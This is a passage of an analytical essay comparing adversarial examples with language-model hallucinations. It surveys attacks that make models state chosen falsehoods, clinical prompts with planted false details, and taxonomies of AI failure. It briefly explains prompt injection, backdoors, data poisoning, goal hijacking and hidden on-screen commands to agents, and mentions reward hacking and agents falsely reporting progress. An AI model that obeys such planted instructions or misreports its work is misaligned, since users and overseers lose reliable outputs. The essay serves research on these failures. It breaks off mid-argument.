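The experiment shows that an attacker can make a language model state a chosen falsehood, much as LabSix made a classifier output "dog". Even when the prompt is a meaningless string with no correct answer, the reply "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller" is false.

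The lightly altered questions are only partly like the skiers. Yao and colleagues limited how many fragments they could replace but did not check that the meaning stayed the same. The prompt that produced Barry Diller contained "Barry", and one that made Vicuna name New York as the US capital contained "NY". A person would notice these changes and might take them as hints. In two of the published examples, LLaMA2 gave the planned falsehood and then corrected it in the next sentence.

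Yao and colleagues also prove that a suitable change to the input can make an attention block, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text, produce any output. However, the proof allows changes of any size and in effect replaces the whole input with the desired output. It also applies equally to true and false outputs. It therefore doesn't establish that small changes to ordinary questions can produce falsehoods.

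The main gap in the argument is its treatment of falsehoods that nobody was trying to produce. The study started with questions the models could answer and false answers chosen in advance, so it doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary questions or show that the same weakness causes those errors. *Varghese*, by contrast, came from a request in plain English, and nobody had chosen the case beforehand. The study's examples do include one ordinary error, in which LLaMA2 answered "the South Pole" to an unaltered question about what landmark at zero degrees latitude divides the hemispheres.

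A proposed defence also leaves the link uncertain. Yao and colleagues had the model refuse to answer when its probabilities for the first word were widely spread. At one setting, it still answered every original question but refused 46.1% of the meaningless strings and 61.5% of the altered questions, so many attacks evidently produce detectable uncertainty. The test did not show whether ordinary hallucinations do the same, because the model could answer all the original questions. Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, detects many wrong answers to ordinary questions, which suggests that some ordinary hallucinations produce a similar signal.

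Later work has tried to remove the hints and the gibberish. *SECA* (2025) searches for rewordings of a question that read naturally, keep its meaning, and lead a model to choose a wrong option and justify it with a false explanation. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses equivalent rewordings to elicit intrinsic hallucinations. These attacks are much closer to the altered photograph, because a reader would see nothing wrong with the input.

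People phrase the same question in many ways, and a model may answer a question correctly but get one natural rewording wrong. The rewording is an adversarial example if an attacker found it by search, but if a user happened to type the same text and got the same reply, the wrong answer is a hallucination. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion.

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested successive versions of language models for misclassification and hallucination, among other faults. In one misclassification task, models had to classify a film review as positive or negative after a small change in wording, such as "jovial" in place of "happy". The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse on both misclassification and hallucination than the versions before and after it. But in the hallucination test, the model had to choose between a correct answer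 and a false one, which is itself a classification task. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model that is easy to fool also invents more.

### False details in clinical prompts

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a more realistic test in 2025. They gave six language models 300 short clinical cases, written with doctors' help, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a hallucination when the model accepted the invented detail or elaborated on it. They ran each model under three settings, which produced 5,400 responses.

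Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the six models. Instructing the models to use only validated clinical information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models' word choices less random did not help significantly. The models are now more than a year old, so the exact rates matter less than the effect of the instruction. Because the instruction added no medical knowledge, the models could evidently avoid endorsing the invented detail in many cases but did not do so by default.

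Omar and colleagues called their method an adversarial hallucination attack, but a busy doctor could produce the same input by misremembering the name of a test. Schwartz's requests similarly assumed that supporting precedents existed, although he named no false case himself.

The planted detail also changes how the model should answer. A good reply to a case that mentions a nonexistent disease would point out that the disease is unknown. A model that discusses it like any other disease has failed to respond to a change that matters. The closest match in the robustness literature is therefore an invariance example, such as the 3 that is changed into a 5 while the classifier still outputs 3, rather than the photograph of the skiers.

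### Patterns that people find meaningless

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used a computer search to create pictures that looked like static or abstract designs to people but that classifiers labeled confidently. A network trained on handwritten digits labeled such pictures with more than 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet's photographs labeled one set of patterned images with a median confidence of about 88%. Zhou and Firestone later used these images when they asked people to guess the machine's answers.

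Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra class for meaningless pictures. On ImageNet, median confidence in newly created patterns fell to about 12%, but on digits, new patterns still got confident labels.

An attacker made these pictures, so they are adversarial examples under any definition that relies on intent. But the attacker had no original picture to perturb, and none of the available labels is correct. The output also fits the clinical meaning of hallucination better than the "dog" label does, because a person sees nothing in the picture that matches the label.

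Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, looked inside models for a link between such cases and false text. They gave an image model 1.3 million pictures of pure random noise and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate concepts. Many of the concepts they found in the noise had a clear meaning, because the real photographs that most strongly activated each concept had closely related labels. They then strengthened single concepts while the model processed unrelated photographs. For some concepts, this changed the model's label to match the concept in all 32 photographs tested, so those concepts were not just a by-product of the tool.

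Scrambling real inputs had a similar effect. When the researchers cut photographs into pieces and shuffled them, or shuffled the words of a text, more concepts became active, especially in the middle layers. Smaller pieces produced a larger increase. The researchers also asked a small language model, Gemma 2B, to summarise documents, and could predict how unfaithful its summary would be from the concepts active while it processed the prompt.

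These results suggest a possible common cause for several errors, including the classifier that labeled white noise "horse" and the translator that turned random typing into sentences. When the input gives little guidance, the model may default to familiar concepts. This explanation fits the skiers less well, since that photograph was clear. It is only suggestive for *Varghese*, because Schwartz's prompt was well-formed English but had no answer in the legal record.

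Models also miss patterns that people see. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can recognise a large shape or object from small local cues. Seven people averaged 66% on a sample of the items. Across the benchmark's 12 groups of tasks, no model had a median score above about 8%, but on one group the best model scored 88%, compared with 71% for people. Missing a shape that is present is a perceptual error, but it would be strange to call it a "hallucination".

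### Photographs and recordings that nobody altered

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues showed in 2019 that unaltered photographs can be adversarial examples. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they collected photographs from public websites and removed those that a common classifier, ResNet-50, labeled correctly. They kept 7,500 difficult ones in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, a classifier with a different design, labeled only about 2% of them correctly, roughly 90 percentage points below its usual accuracy. In one example, a classifier labeled a squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence.

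The photographs were chosen because a model failed on them, so they count as adversarial under a definition that includes chosen inputs, but not under NIST's. DenseNet-121's low score on them resembles the transfer of attacks between models, although no perturbation is involved. It suggests that different classifiers share weaknesses on ordinary scenes.

Captioning programs make comparable errors in words. Anna Rohrbach and colleagues studied this in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, published in 2018. They checked the objects named in each caption against 80 kinds of object that people had marked or described in the image, and computed

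hallucination rate = objects named but absent ÷ all objects named.

One program described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was absent, so its hallucination rate is 1/3. The caption still scored higher on a standard measure of caption quality than a shorter one without the bench. Rohrbach and colleagues found that programs that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that a language model would make without access to the image. People on phones often sit on benches, so "bench" was a likely word in that sentence.

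In this error, a model misidentifies an image's contents, as with the skiers, but the cause can be language patterns, as with *Varghese*. Recent work still treats the problem as hallucination. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) uses samples written by people to build a detailed benchmark for it. Researchers have found that attackers can cause the same symptom, because small changes to an image can make a vision-language model report objects that are not there.

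Speech recognition errors can occur with no attacker and sometimes almost no stimulus. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper in 2024 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38% of those cases, the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence or contained made-up facts about a person. In one recording, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, but Whisper's transcript described someone killing a number of people.

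Whisper invented text at a rate of about 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Koenecke and colleagues linked the difference to longer pauses, which are common in aphasia. De Boer and colleagues find "hallucination" fitting for such text, but the text is also a recognition error, because Whisper's task, like a classifier's, is to match its output to the input. Anyone with the recording can find out what was said by listening to it.

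### Easy questions that current models get wrong

Models have improved greatly since most of these studies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, which differ in names, layout or other details but require the same skill. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four for each variant.

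| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

On a single try, the best models do better than individual people working without tools, who correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family. The strictest measure is still useful because it shows whether a model's errors are consistent or intermittent. GPT-6.2 Astra's second and third figures are almost the same, so it nearly always gets a question either right every time or wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's figures are 31 points apart, so it often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. Averaged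 over all 18 models, the two kinds of error contributed about equally to the shortfall on the strictest measure.

Farquhar and colleagues could count only the shifting errors as confabulations. Kim and colleagues' definition suggests the opposite classification, but it does not apply directly here because the variants are not paraphrases and may have different answers. Neither definition depends on whether the model misread a picture, which was the main cause of the errors. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

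Another 8% of wrong answers came from answering a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This is the Moses illusion again, and it occurred without anyone attacking the model. Extra reasoning helped with text far more than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on the strictest measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

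The pattern of errors across variants looks like adversarial vulnerability. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced only 11. Attackers look for small changes that leave a task equally easy for people but defeat many separate models, but here the question writers had made the change by hand.

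Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models failed on it, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered their photographs. The error rates therefore do not represent performance on everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the questions were finished, so the weaknesses are not limited to the models used for filtering. *HumanSightBench* (2026) chose its 2,876 visual questions by confirming that people could solve them, regardless of how models performed, and also found consistent weaknesses.

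A wrong answer about a picture does not by itself show whether the model misread the picture or made something up. *StateSight* (2026) asked models to explain their answers to spatial puzzles and sorted the errors in the explanations. The most common error was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image, followed by reasoning about it incorrectly. A few explanations contained invented visual facts, and some combined several types of error.

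## Taxonomies of AI failure and where they place the two errors

A taxonomy of failure sorts the ways systems go wrong into named classes, usually so that engineers can choose a remedy or investigators can compare cases. Most published taxonomies of AI failure separate the skiers labeled "dog" from the invented *Varghese* decision, or have a clear place for only one of them. These taxonomies sort failures by an attacker's intent, the resulting harm, or the part of a system that broke, and were not meant to settle what "hallucination" means. The sorting criterion largely determines where each error goes.

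### Intent

An early attempt to put attacks and accidents in one list came from two researchers at Microsoft and three at Harvard. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, call a failure intentional when an active adversary is trying to subvert the system. They call it unintentional when the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They name 11 classes of the first kind and 6 of the second:

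- Intentional: perturbation attacks, poisoning of training data, model inversion, membership inference, model stealing, reprogramming, adversarial examples in the physical world, recovery of training data by a malicious provider, supply-chain attacks, backdoors, and exploits of ordinary software bugs.
- Unintentional: reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift, natural adversarial examples, common corruption, and incomplete testing.

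The skiers example belongs in the first class of intentional failures, perturbation attacks, in which an attacker "stealthily modifies the query to get a desired response". In one of the taxonomy's examples, noise added to an X-ray image changes a model's prediction from normal to abnormal.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also record whether each attack breaks the usual technical rules of access, because they had noticed that lawyers and programmers tended to think of these attacks as ordinary data theft. They found that perturbation attacks and six other classes do not break these rules. LabSix, for example, sent pictures to Google's service as any customer could. The taxonomy lists a perturbation attack as a breach of integrity, which it defines as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. That definition fits the skiers example badly, since LabSix modified only its own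 picture.

This scheme has no class for *Varghese*. Its six unintentional classes come from work on image recognition and on software that learns by trial and error, although one could argue that ChatGPT's output was "formally correct" because the program produced likely text as designed. Incomplete testing is the nearest class, but it would cover almost any fault that a developer failed to find. The taxonomy's age does not fully explain the gap, since researchers had described hallucinated translations by 2018. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention translation software, but only as a target for attackers.

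They revised an earlier version after trying it with teams at Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. Microsoft then changed its development process so that engineers would check for these threats. This is good evidence that people found the list usable, but it doesn't show that two engineers would put the same failure in the same class.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, divide intent more finely. A failure can be accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. It is negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have, and intentional if somebody caused it deliberately but without malice. They also code each failure by its consequences, by how hard it would have been to prevent, and by the stage of the product's life at which the fault entered. They adapted an earlier scheme of Yampolskiy's and applied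 it to reported failures, mostly from 2016 to 2019. Three of their examples resemble the two errors:

| Reported failure | Consequence | Intent | Prevention | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network "hallucinated sheep" in pictures without any | Mental, for individuals | Accidental | Some difficulty | Development |
| Fake pictures of pizza earned points in a Domino's app | Financial, for a company | Malicious | Great difficulty | Concept |
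| A text generator wrote weird descriptions of Bitcoin | Cultural, for a community | Accidental | Some difficulty | Design |

The only one that they call a hallucination is an image classifier's error, and nobody had attacked that classifier.

By these definitions, the mislabelled photograph of skiers is an intentional failure, not a malicious one, because LabSix wanted to demonstrate a weakness. A criminal who submitted the same photograph and got the same label would have caused a malicious failure. *Varghese* is probably a negligent failure, since Meta warned users about confident false statements from its chatbots before ChatGPT existed. But the negligence could be OpenAI's or Schwartz's, because Scott and Yampolskiy consider intent in the "origin or propagation" of a failure. The code for prevention also depends on whose actions are considered, because Schwartz could easily have prevented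 the harm by looking up the case, whereas OpenAI would have had great difficulty stopping its model from inventing cases. Scott and Yampolskiy concede that judgements about intent and prevention inevitably vary from person to person.

### Two documents from NIST

NIST has published one scheme that covers attacks and another that covers the risks of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the scheme for attacks, reviewed the literature and consulted specialists. They sort attacks by five criteria: the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their index arranges the classes mainly by goal and separates generative AI from predictive AI, which includes image classifiers:

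| Heading | Attacks on predictive AI | Attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion, black-box evasion, clean-label poisoning, targeted poisoning, model poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label backdoors | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
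| Privacy | Model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection, backdoor poisoning, membership inference, prompt extraction, data extraction, training data attacks, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse | None | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model itself. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot change the labels. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong output when it appears in an input. Prompt injection overrides a developer's instructions with text from an attacker, who may type it directly or plant it in a document the model will read.

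LabSix's attack on the skiers image fits only one entry, black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). Black-box evasion is an integrity violation, which Vassilev and colleagues define as deliberate interference that makes a system produce predictions in line with the attacker's objective. This definition suits the attack better than the 2019 one because it doesn't require anyone to modify the system.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not cover *Varghese*, because it excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, "such as inaccuracy". Its entry for "misaligned outputs" does not apply either, since that is a kind of integrity violation and therefore requires an attacker. The same false precedent could have counted as the result of an attack if someone had planted it on a website and a chatbot with a search tool had then cited it.

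The companion scheme, NIST's profile of generative AI, lists 12 risks:

1. Information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias or homogenization
7. Human-AI configuration
8. Information integrity
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
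12. Value chain and component integration

NIST drew up the list under a 2023 presidential order, with help from a public working group and written comments. It left out risks that lacked evidence at the time. The list is alphabetical.

*Varghese* is a confabulation, and a footnote describes legal confabulations as pervasive in the leading models of 2024. *Mata* also belongs under human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system's output, as Schwartz did.

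The altered photograph of skiers does not strictly belong in any of NIST's categories, because Google's classifier was not generative. For a chatbot that accepts pictures, such an attack would most obviously fall under information security, where NIST discusses prompt injection and describes it as modifying a system's input so that the system behaves in unintended ways. But NIST's short definition of that risk mentions attacks on training data, code and model weights, and altering a photograph changes none of these.

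A footnote gives one way to group the 12 risks, with confabulation under technical or model risks and information security under misuse by humans. This resembles the 2019 scheme's division between unintentional and intentional failures.

Both kinds of error appear under information integrity, where NIST warns that confabulations can spread misinformation and that "very subtle changes to text or images can manipulate human and machine perception". In this class, they share an effect on the public's information. They can appear together because NIST names some risks after their outcome and others after their source or the thing at risk, which also means that one incident can easily fall under several headings.

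### Microsoft's taxonomy for agents

Later taxonomies deal with AI agents. In April 2025 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find faults, published a taxonomy that classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and a safety failure as one that affects the responsible use of AI, often by harming users or society. A novel failure occurs only in agents, while an existing one also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents.

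Microsoft gives hallucinations as an example of an existing failure. Its definitions suggest that *Varghese* would be a safety failure, because the harm fell on a user, his client and a court. The same error would be more serious if an agent wrote and filed the brief, because no lawyer would have a chance to notice it. The misclassification of the skiers would be an existing security failure, because attacks on classifiers are older than agents of this kind.

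Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method in which people list the ways a system could fail and trace the consequences of each. The team began with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, checked the list with other groups in the company, and then interviewed outside developers. It analysed both current agents and ones it expected to exist in the future, so some classes were predictions.

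A year of testing led to a revision in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven classes:

- compromise of the plugins, tools or templates that an agent takes from outside suppliers
- goal hijacking
- false claims of identity or authority between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen
- contamination of a session's context
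- abuse of plugins and of the protocol that connects models to tools
- disclosure of an agent's capabilities or internal design

All seven are attacks or vulnerabilities. The visual attack is the closest to the skiers example. It uses content that looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent. Microsoft's examples include text too small for people to read and images with embedded commands. LabSix's photograph also looked harmless, but it contained no instructions. An agent that obeys tiny text may have read the screen correctly and failed only by treating the text as a command, whereas Google's classifier misidentified what the picture showed.

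Context contamination, in which an adversary introduces data early in a session to bias the agent's later reasoning, is closer to the false medical details that researchers planted in clinical prompts. In *Mata*, ChatGPT itself had invented *Varghese* before Schwartz asked whether the case was real, and its answer continued a conversation that already contained the invention. Microsoft's description requires an adversary, so *Mata* would not count as context contamination.

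### Schemes built from recorded failures

Another way to build a taxonomy is to collect failures first and look for classes among them. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and failure involving deployed AI systems. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, give each incident three sets of labels: what the system was for, how it worked, and what technical fault caused the failure.

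News reports usually make a system's purpose clear, but seldom its fault. Annotators look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, use these to judge which methods were likely, and infer possible faults from both. They mark each label "known" or "potential" and, where they can, link it to a passage in a report. They can also create new labels, so the list of faults is not fixed.

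At publication, Pittaras and McGregor had annotated 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 purposes, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes. They marked 51.32% of the labels as only "potential", which seems to fairly reflect how much outsiders can learn about a commercial system from news reports.

*Mata* would qualify as an incident, with legal research or question answering as the purpose and a transformer network as the method. Its causes would mostly be "potential", since the court record doesn't show what happened inside ChatGPT. The skiers are a doubtful case because, although the attack worked on a commercial service, the students carried it out as a demonstration and nobody was harmed. Even if the database included both, sharing a label for purpose or method would not make them one class of failure, and several causes could apply to each.

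In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues used a collection of cases to argue that many AI products do not work, and that debates about ethics often assume they do. They divided the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication, such as exaggerated claims about a product. The skiers belong under failures after deployment, which include failure under adversarial attack. *Varghese* could be an engineering failure, or a failure of communication if OpenAI had not made clear to lawyers that its chatbot was not a search engine. This is one of the few general schemes that count both attacks and ordinary malfunctions as ways a product can fail to work.

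MAST, a taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), covers systems in which several language-model agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification or termination. Neither error has a class of its own. If one agent invented the *Varghese* case and a second approved the brief without looking it up, MAST would be most useful for describing the second agent's mistake.

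The largest of these collections appeared in October 2026. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, drew up an initial list from 397 failures described in research papers. They then tested and extended it with 1,196 failures that programmers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They added a type only when several GitHub reports showed the same mechanism and no existing type fitted, and went back over earlier cases after each change. The result has 65 types in 16 families. Annotators also record three other things about each failure:

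- whether the agent, outside conditions or both were responsible
- at which of five stages the failure arose, from the model's original training to the final response
- which of six capabilities it involved, such as perception, reasoning or taking action

Suppose an agent's request to an outside service fails. If the agent made up a wrong setting for the request, the agent is responsible and the failure type is tool misuse. If the request was valid but the service was down, outside conditions are responsible. The user sees much the same thing in both cases, but only the first requires a change to the agent.

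Neither original error qualifies, because Li and colleagues excluded pure model failures that involved no tools or workflow. Both would qualify if an agent made them. A legal agent that found the right cases but added *Varghese* to its final memo would have failed at the last stage, and the agent would be responsible. An agent's misreading of the altered photograph would probably count as a "perception interpretation failure". Responsibility might be mixed, since the attacker supplied the picture and the agent misread it.

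Perception failures made up 8.6% of the cases from papers but 1.0% of those from GitHub, while failures of outside tools and services made up 2.8% and 26.3%. Li and colleagues warn that these shares reflect what each group notices and reports, not how often each failure happens. A taxonomy can therefore depend heavily on its sources, and one built from GitHub cases alone might not have included a type for misread images.

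*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a smaller scheme for agents, which sorts ten failure modes by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, the control of its steps, or its actions. It has no class for hallucination. "Hallucinated progress", apparently a false report that work has advanced, is only a subtype of action mismatch, in which an agent's action doesn't match its reasoning. *Varghese* would probably count as insufficient context, because the model lacked the legal record. The skiers would come closest to wrong context, which covers the use of misleading input.

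### A psychiatric scheme

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, makes the fullest use of clinical vocabulary. It describes 32 disorders of AI systems in the style of a psychiatric manual, with Latin and English names. *Varghese* fits easily under "synthetic confabulation", one of the disorders of knowledge.

The diagnostic format suits a tendency that a model shows across many conversations, which is roughly what a clinician looks for in a patient. It suits the skiers mislabeled as a dog less well, because that error depended on one doctored picture. One could call the model's underlying weakness a disorder, but the "dog" label itself is more like the effect of a drug given secretly to a healthy person. Critics have objected that "hallucination" is stigmatizing and implies that the model has a mind, and the same objections can be raised against the scheme's 32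 diagnoses.

### The placements compared

Some placements in this table come straight from the published classes. Others apply a scheme's definitions to a case its creators did not discuss.

| Scheme | Main basis for sorting | Skiers labeled "dog" | Invented precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intentional or not | Perturbation attack | No class |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Consequence, intent, prevention, stage | Intentional | Probably negligent |
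| Vassilev and colleagues | System, stage, and attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Black-box evasion | Out of scope |
| NIST, generative AI | Outcome, object or source of risk | Out of scope; information security if the model were generative | Confabulation; also human-AI configuration |
| Microsoft, agents | Safety or security; novel or existing | Existing, security | Existing, probably safety |
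| Pittaras and McGregor | Purpose, method, technical cause | Doubtful, since nobody came to harm | Several possible causes |
| Raji and colleagues | Point at which a product fails to work | Failure under adversarial attack | Engineering or communication failure |
| Cemri and colleagues | Design, coordination or checking among agents | No class | No class; failed checking if a second agent approved it |
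| Li and colleagues | Responsibility, type, stage, capability | Out of scope; perception failure in an agent | Out of scope; final-response failure in an agent |
| Bi and colleagues | Reasoning, control or action | Nearest is wrong context | Nearest is insufficient context |
| Watson and Hessami | Disorders modelled on psychiatry | Poor fit | Synthetic confabulation |

None of these schemes has a class containing only the two errors. Schemes that group them together do so under a broad heading, such as NIST's information integrity or the "existing" half of Microsoft's scheme, which also includes bias.

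The separation is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. Vassilev and colleagues left out *Varghese* because they were writing about attacks, and NIST left out the skiers because it was writing about generative AI. Neither omission implies that the two errors differ in kind. The schemes are also not independent of one another. Microsoft presents its agent taxonomy as a continuation of the 2019 work, Siva Kumar contributed to both, and Bi and colleagues drew partly on MAST.

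### Agreement between annotators

A taxonomy is of little use if two people who apply it to the same failure choose different classes. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class. The statistic is 1 when they agree on every case and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

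The correction can be large. Suppose that two people sort 100 failures into attacks and accidents, and each finds 10 attacks. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the cases by chance. If they agree on 88%, only four of the ten attacks on each person's list are also on the other's, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

Li and colleagues give unusually detailed figures. A second annotator, who had practised on other cases and could not see the original labels, coded a sample from each source:

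| Label | 150 failures from GitHub | 80 failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Kappa values between 0.61 and 0.80 commonly count as substantial agreement. In a pilot, before the team had settled its definitions, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to ambiguous borderline cases and different readings of the finer classes. They then rewrote the definitions and added rules for borderline cases. One rule was that annotators should record the stage at which a fault entered, not the stage at which the user noticed it.

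As supplementary evidence, Li and colleagues also compared a human annotator with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Their agreement on failure types on GitHub was 0.81, higher than the 0.65 between two people. However, software had suggested candidate labels during the original coding, which weakens this evidence.

Cemri and colleagues report a higher kappa for MAST, 0.88, which their annotators reached after discussing disagreements and revising the definitions. The two results are not directly comparable because MAST has 14 modes while the other scheme has 65 types, and the annotators labeled different cases.

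It can even be hard to decide whether a failure fits a scheme. Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 modes and concluded that 33 of 50 sampled failures did not fit MAST. When they inspected the same failures individually, they counted 39. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, or 72%, but with those totals they would agree on about 59% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.32. Their finding that MAST misses most of the GitHub failures may well be right, but the classification of any single failure is unreliable.

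Annotators may disagree because the classes overlap, the definitions are vague, they need more training, or the records lack the necessary facts. In the pilot, the definitions seem to have been a large part of the problem, although the second annotator's training may also have improved agreement. Better definitions would help less with the AI Incident Database, where the facts are often missing. Pittaras and McGregor planned to set minimum levels of agreement for later releases.

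Even if two people separated errors about pictures from errors in text with a kappa close to 1, they might learn nothing about causes or remedies from the division. Agreement on *Varghese* and the skiers would probably be high under almost any scheme, because a judge and a research team documented them so thoroughly. But someone who saw only the photograph and the label "dog" could not tell whether anyone had attacked the classifier, and so could not apply a scheme based on intent.

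Researchers can avoid the missing-facts problem by causing the failures themselves. Bi and colleagues took records of agents that had completed their tasks, introduced faults of known types, and kept the cases in which the task then failed. They then asked language models to identify the type of each fault. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from late 2025, was right 18.15% of the time, though newer models may do better. The test shows how hard it is to find a cause in a long record, even when the fault was designed to fit a class.

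### Failures with two classes or none

In the 2019 taxonomy, the class of a wrong diagnosis from a noisy X-ray depends on the source of the noise. The failure is a perturbation attack if an attacker added the noise, and a common corruption, which is unintentional, if the scanner did. The distinction would help a hospital decide whether to replace its scanner or report an attack to the police, but a programmer might make the same change to the model in both cases.

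Natural adversarial examples, such as the unaltered squirrel image that a classifier labeled a sea lion, are harder to place. Siva Kumar and colleagues count them as unintentional because nobody perturbed the input, yet define them as inputs found by deliberately searching for ones that a model gets wrong. Vassilev and colleagues require a modified input for an adversarial example and exclude ordinary inaccuracy, so the squirrel image has no clear place in their scheme unless someone uses it in an attack.

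Failures caused by art can also be hard to code as accidental or intentional. Scott and Yampolskiy describe the artist Tom White, who makes abstract pictures that social media filters flag as nudity, and they code the failure as accidental. If White designs the pictures to set off the filters, "intentional" would be the better code, although the failure is still an accident from the filter maker's side.

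How to classify an invented disease in a clinical prompt depends on who typed it. If an attacker did, it could be a prompt injection, in the broad sense of a modified input that makes the system misbehave, but NIST's scheme for attacks has no class for a doctor's mistake. Under NIST's other scheme, the model's confident account of the disease is a confabulation in both cases.

One incident can also contain both errors. Suppose an agent receives the altered photograph of the skiers, labels it a dog, and writes a caption that gives the dog a breed and an owner. The mislabeling is an adversarial error, and the breed and owner are invented. Li and colleagues ask annotators to choose one primary stage and capability, preferably where the fault entered, so annotators would probably classify the whole incident as a perception failure. The statistics would then omit the invented owner unless an annotator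 recorded it as a separate fault. Pittaras and McGregor allow any number of causes for each incident, so their annotators could record both errors without deciding which matters more.

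## Arguments for and against a single category

Published taxonomies do not settle whether labeling the skiers "dog" and inventing the *Varghese* decision belong in one category, so deciding this requires comparing the two errors directly.

### The case for one category

The argument for a single category runs as follows:

1. Both errors are outputs that conflict with an accepted answer and show no sign of doubt.
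2. Both come from models that engineers have fitted to data.
3. Both appear where the data give little guidance.
4. The two errors are therefore one kind of failure.

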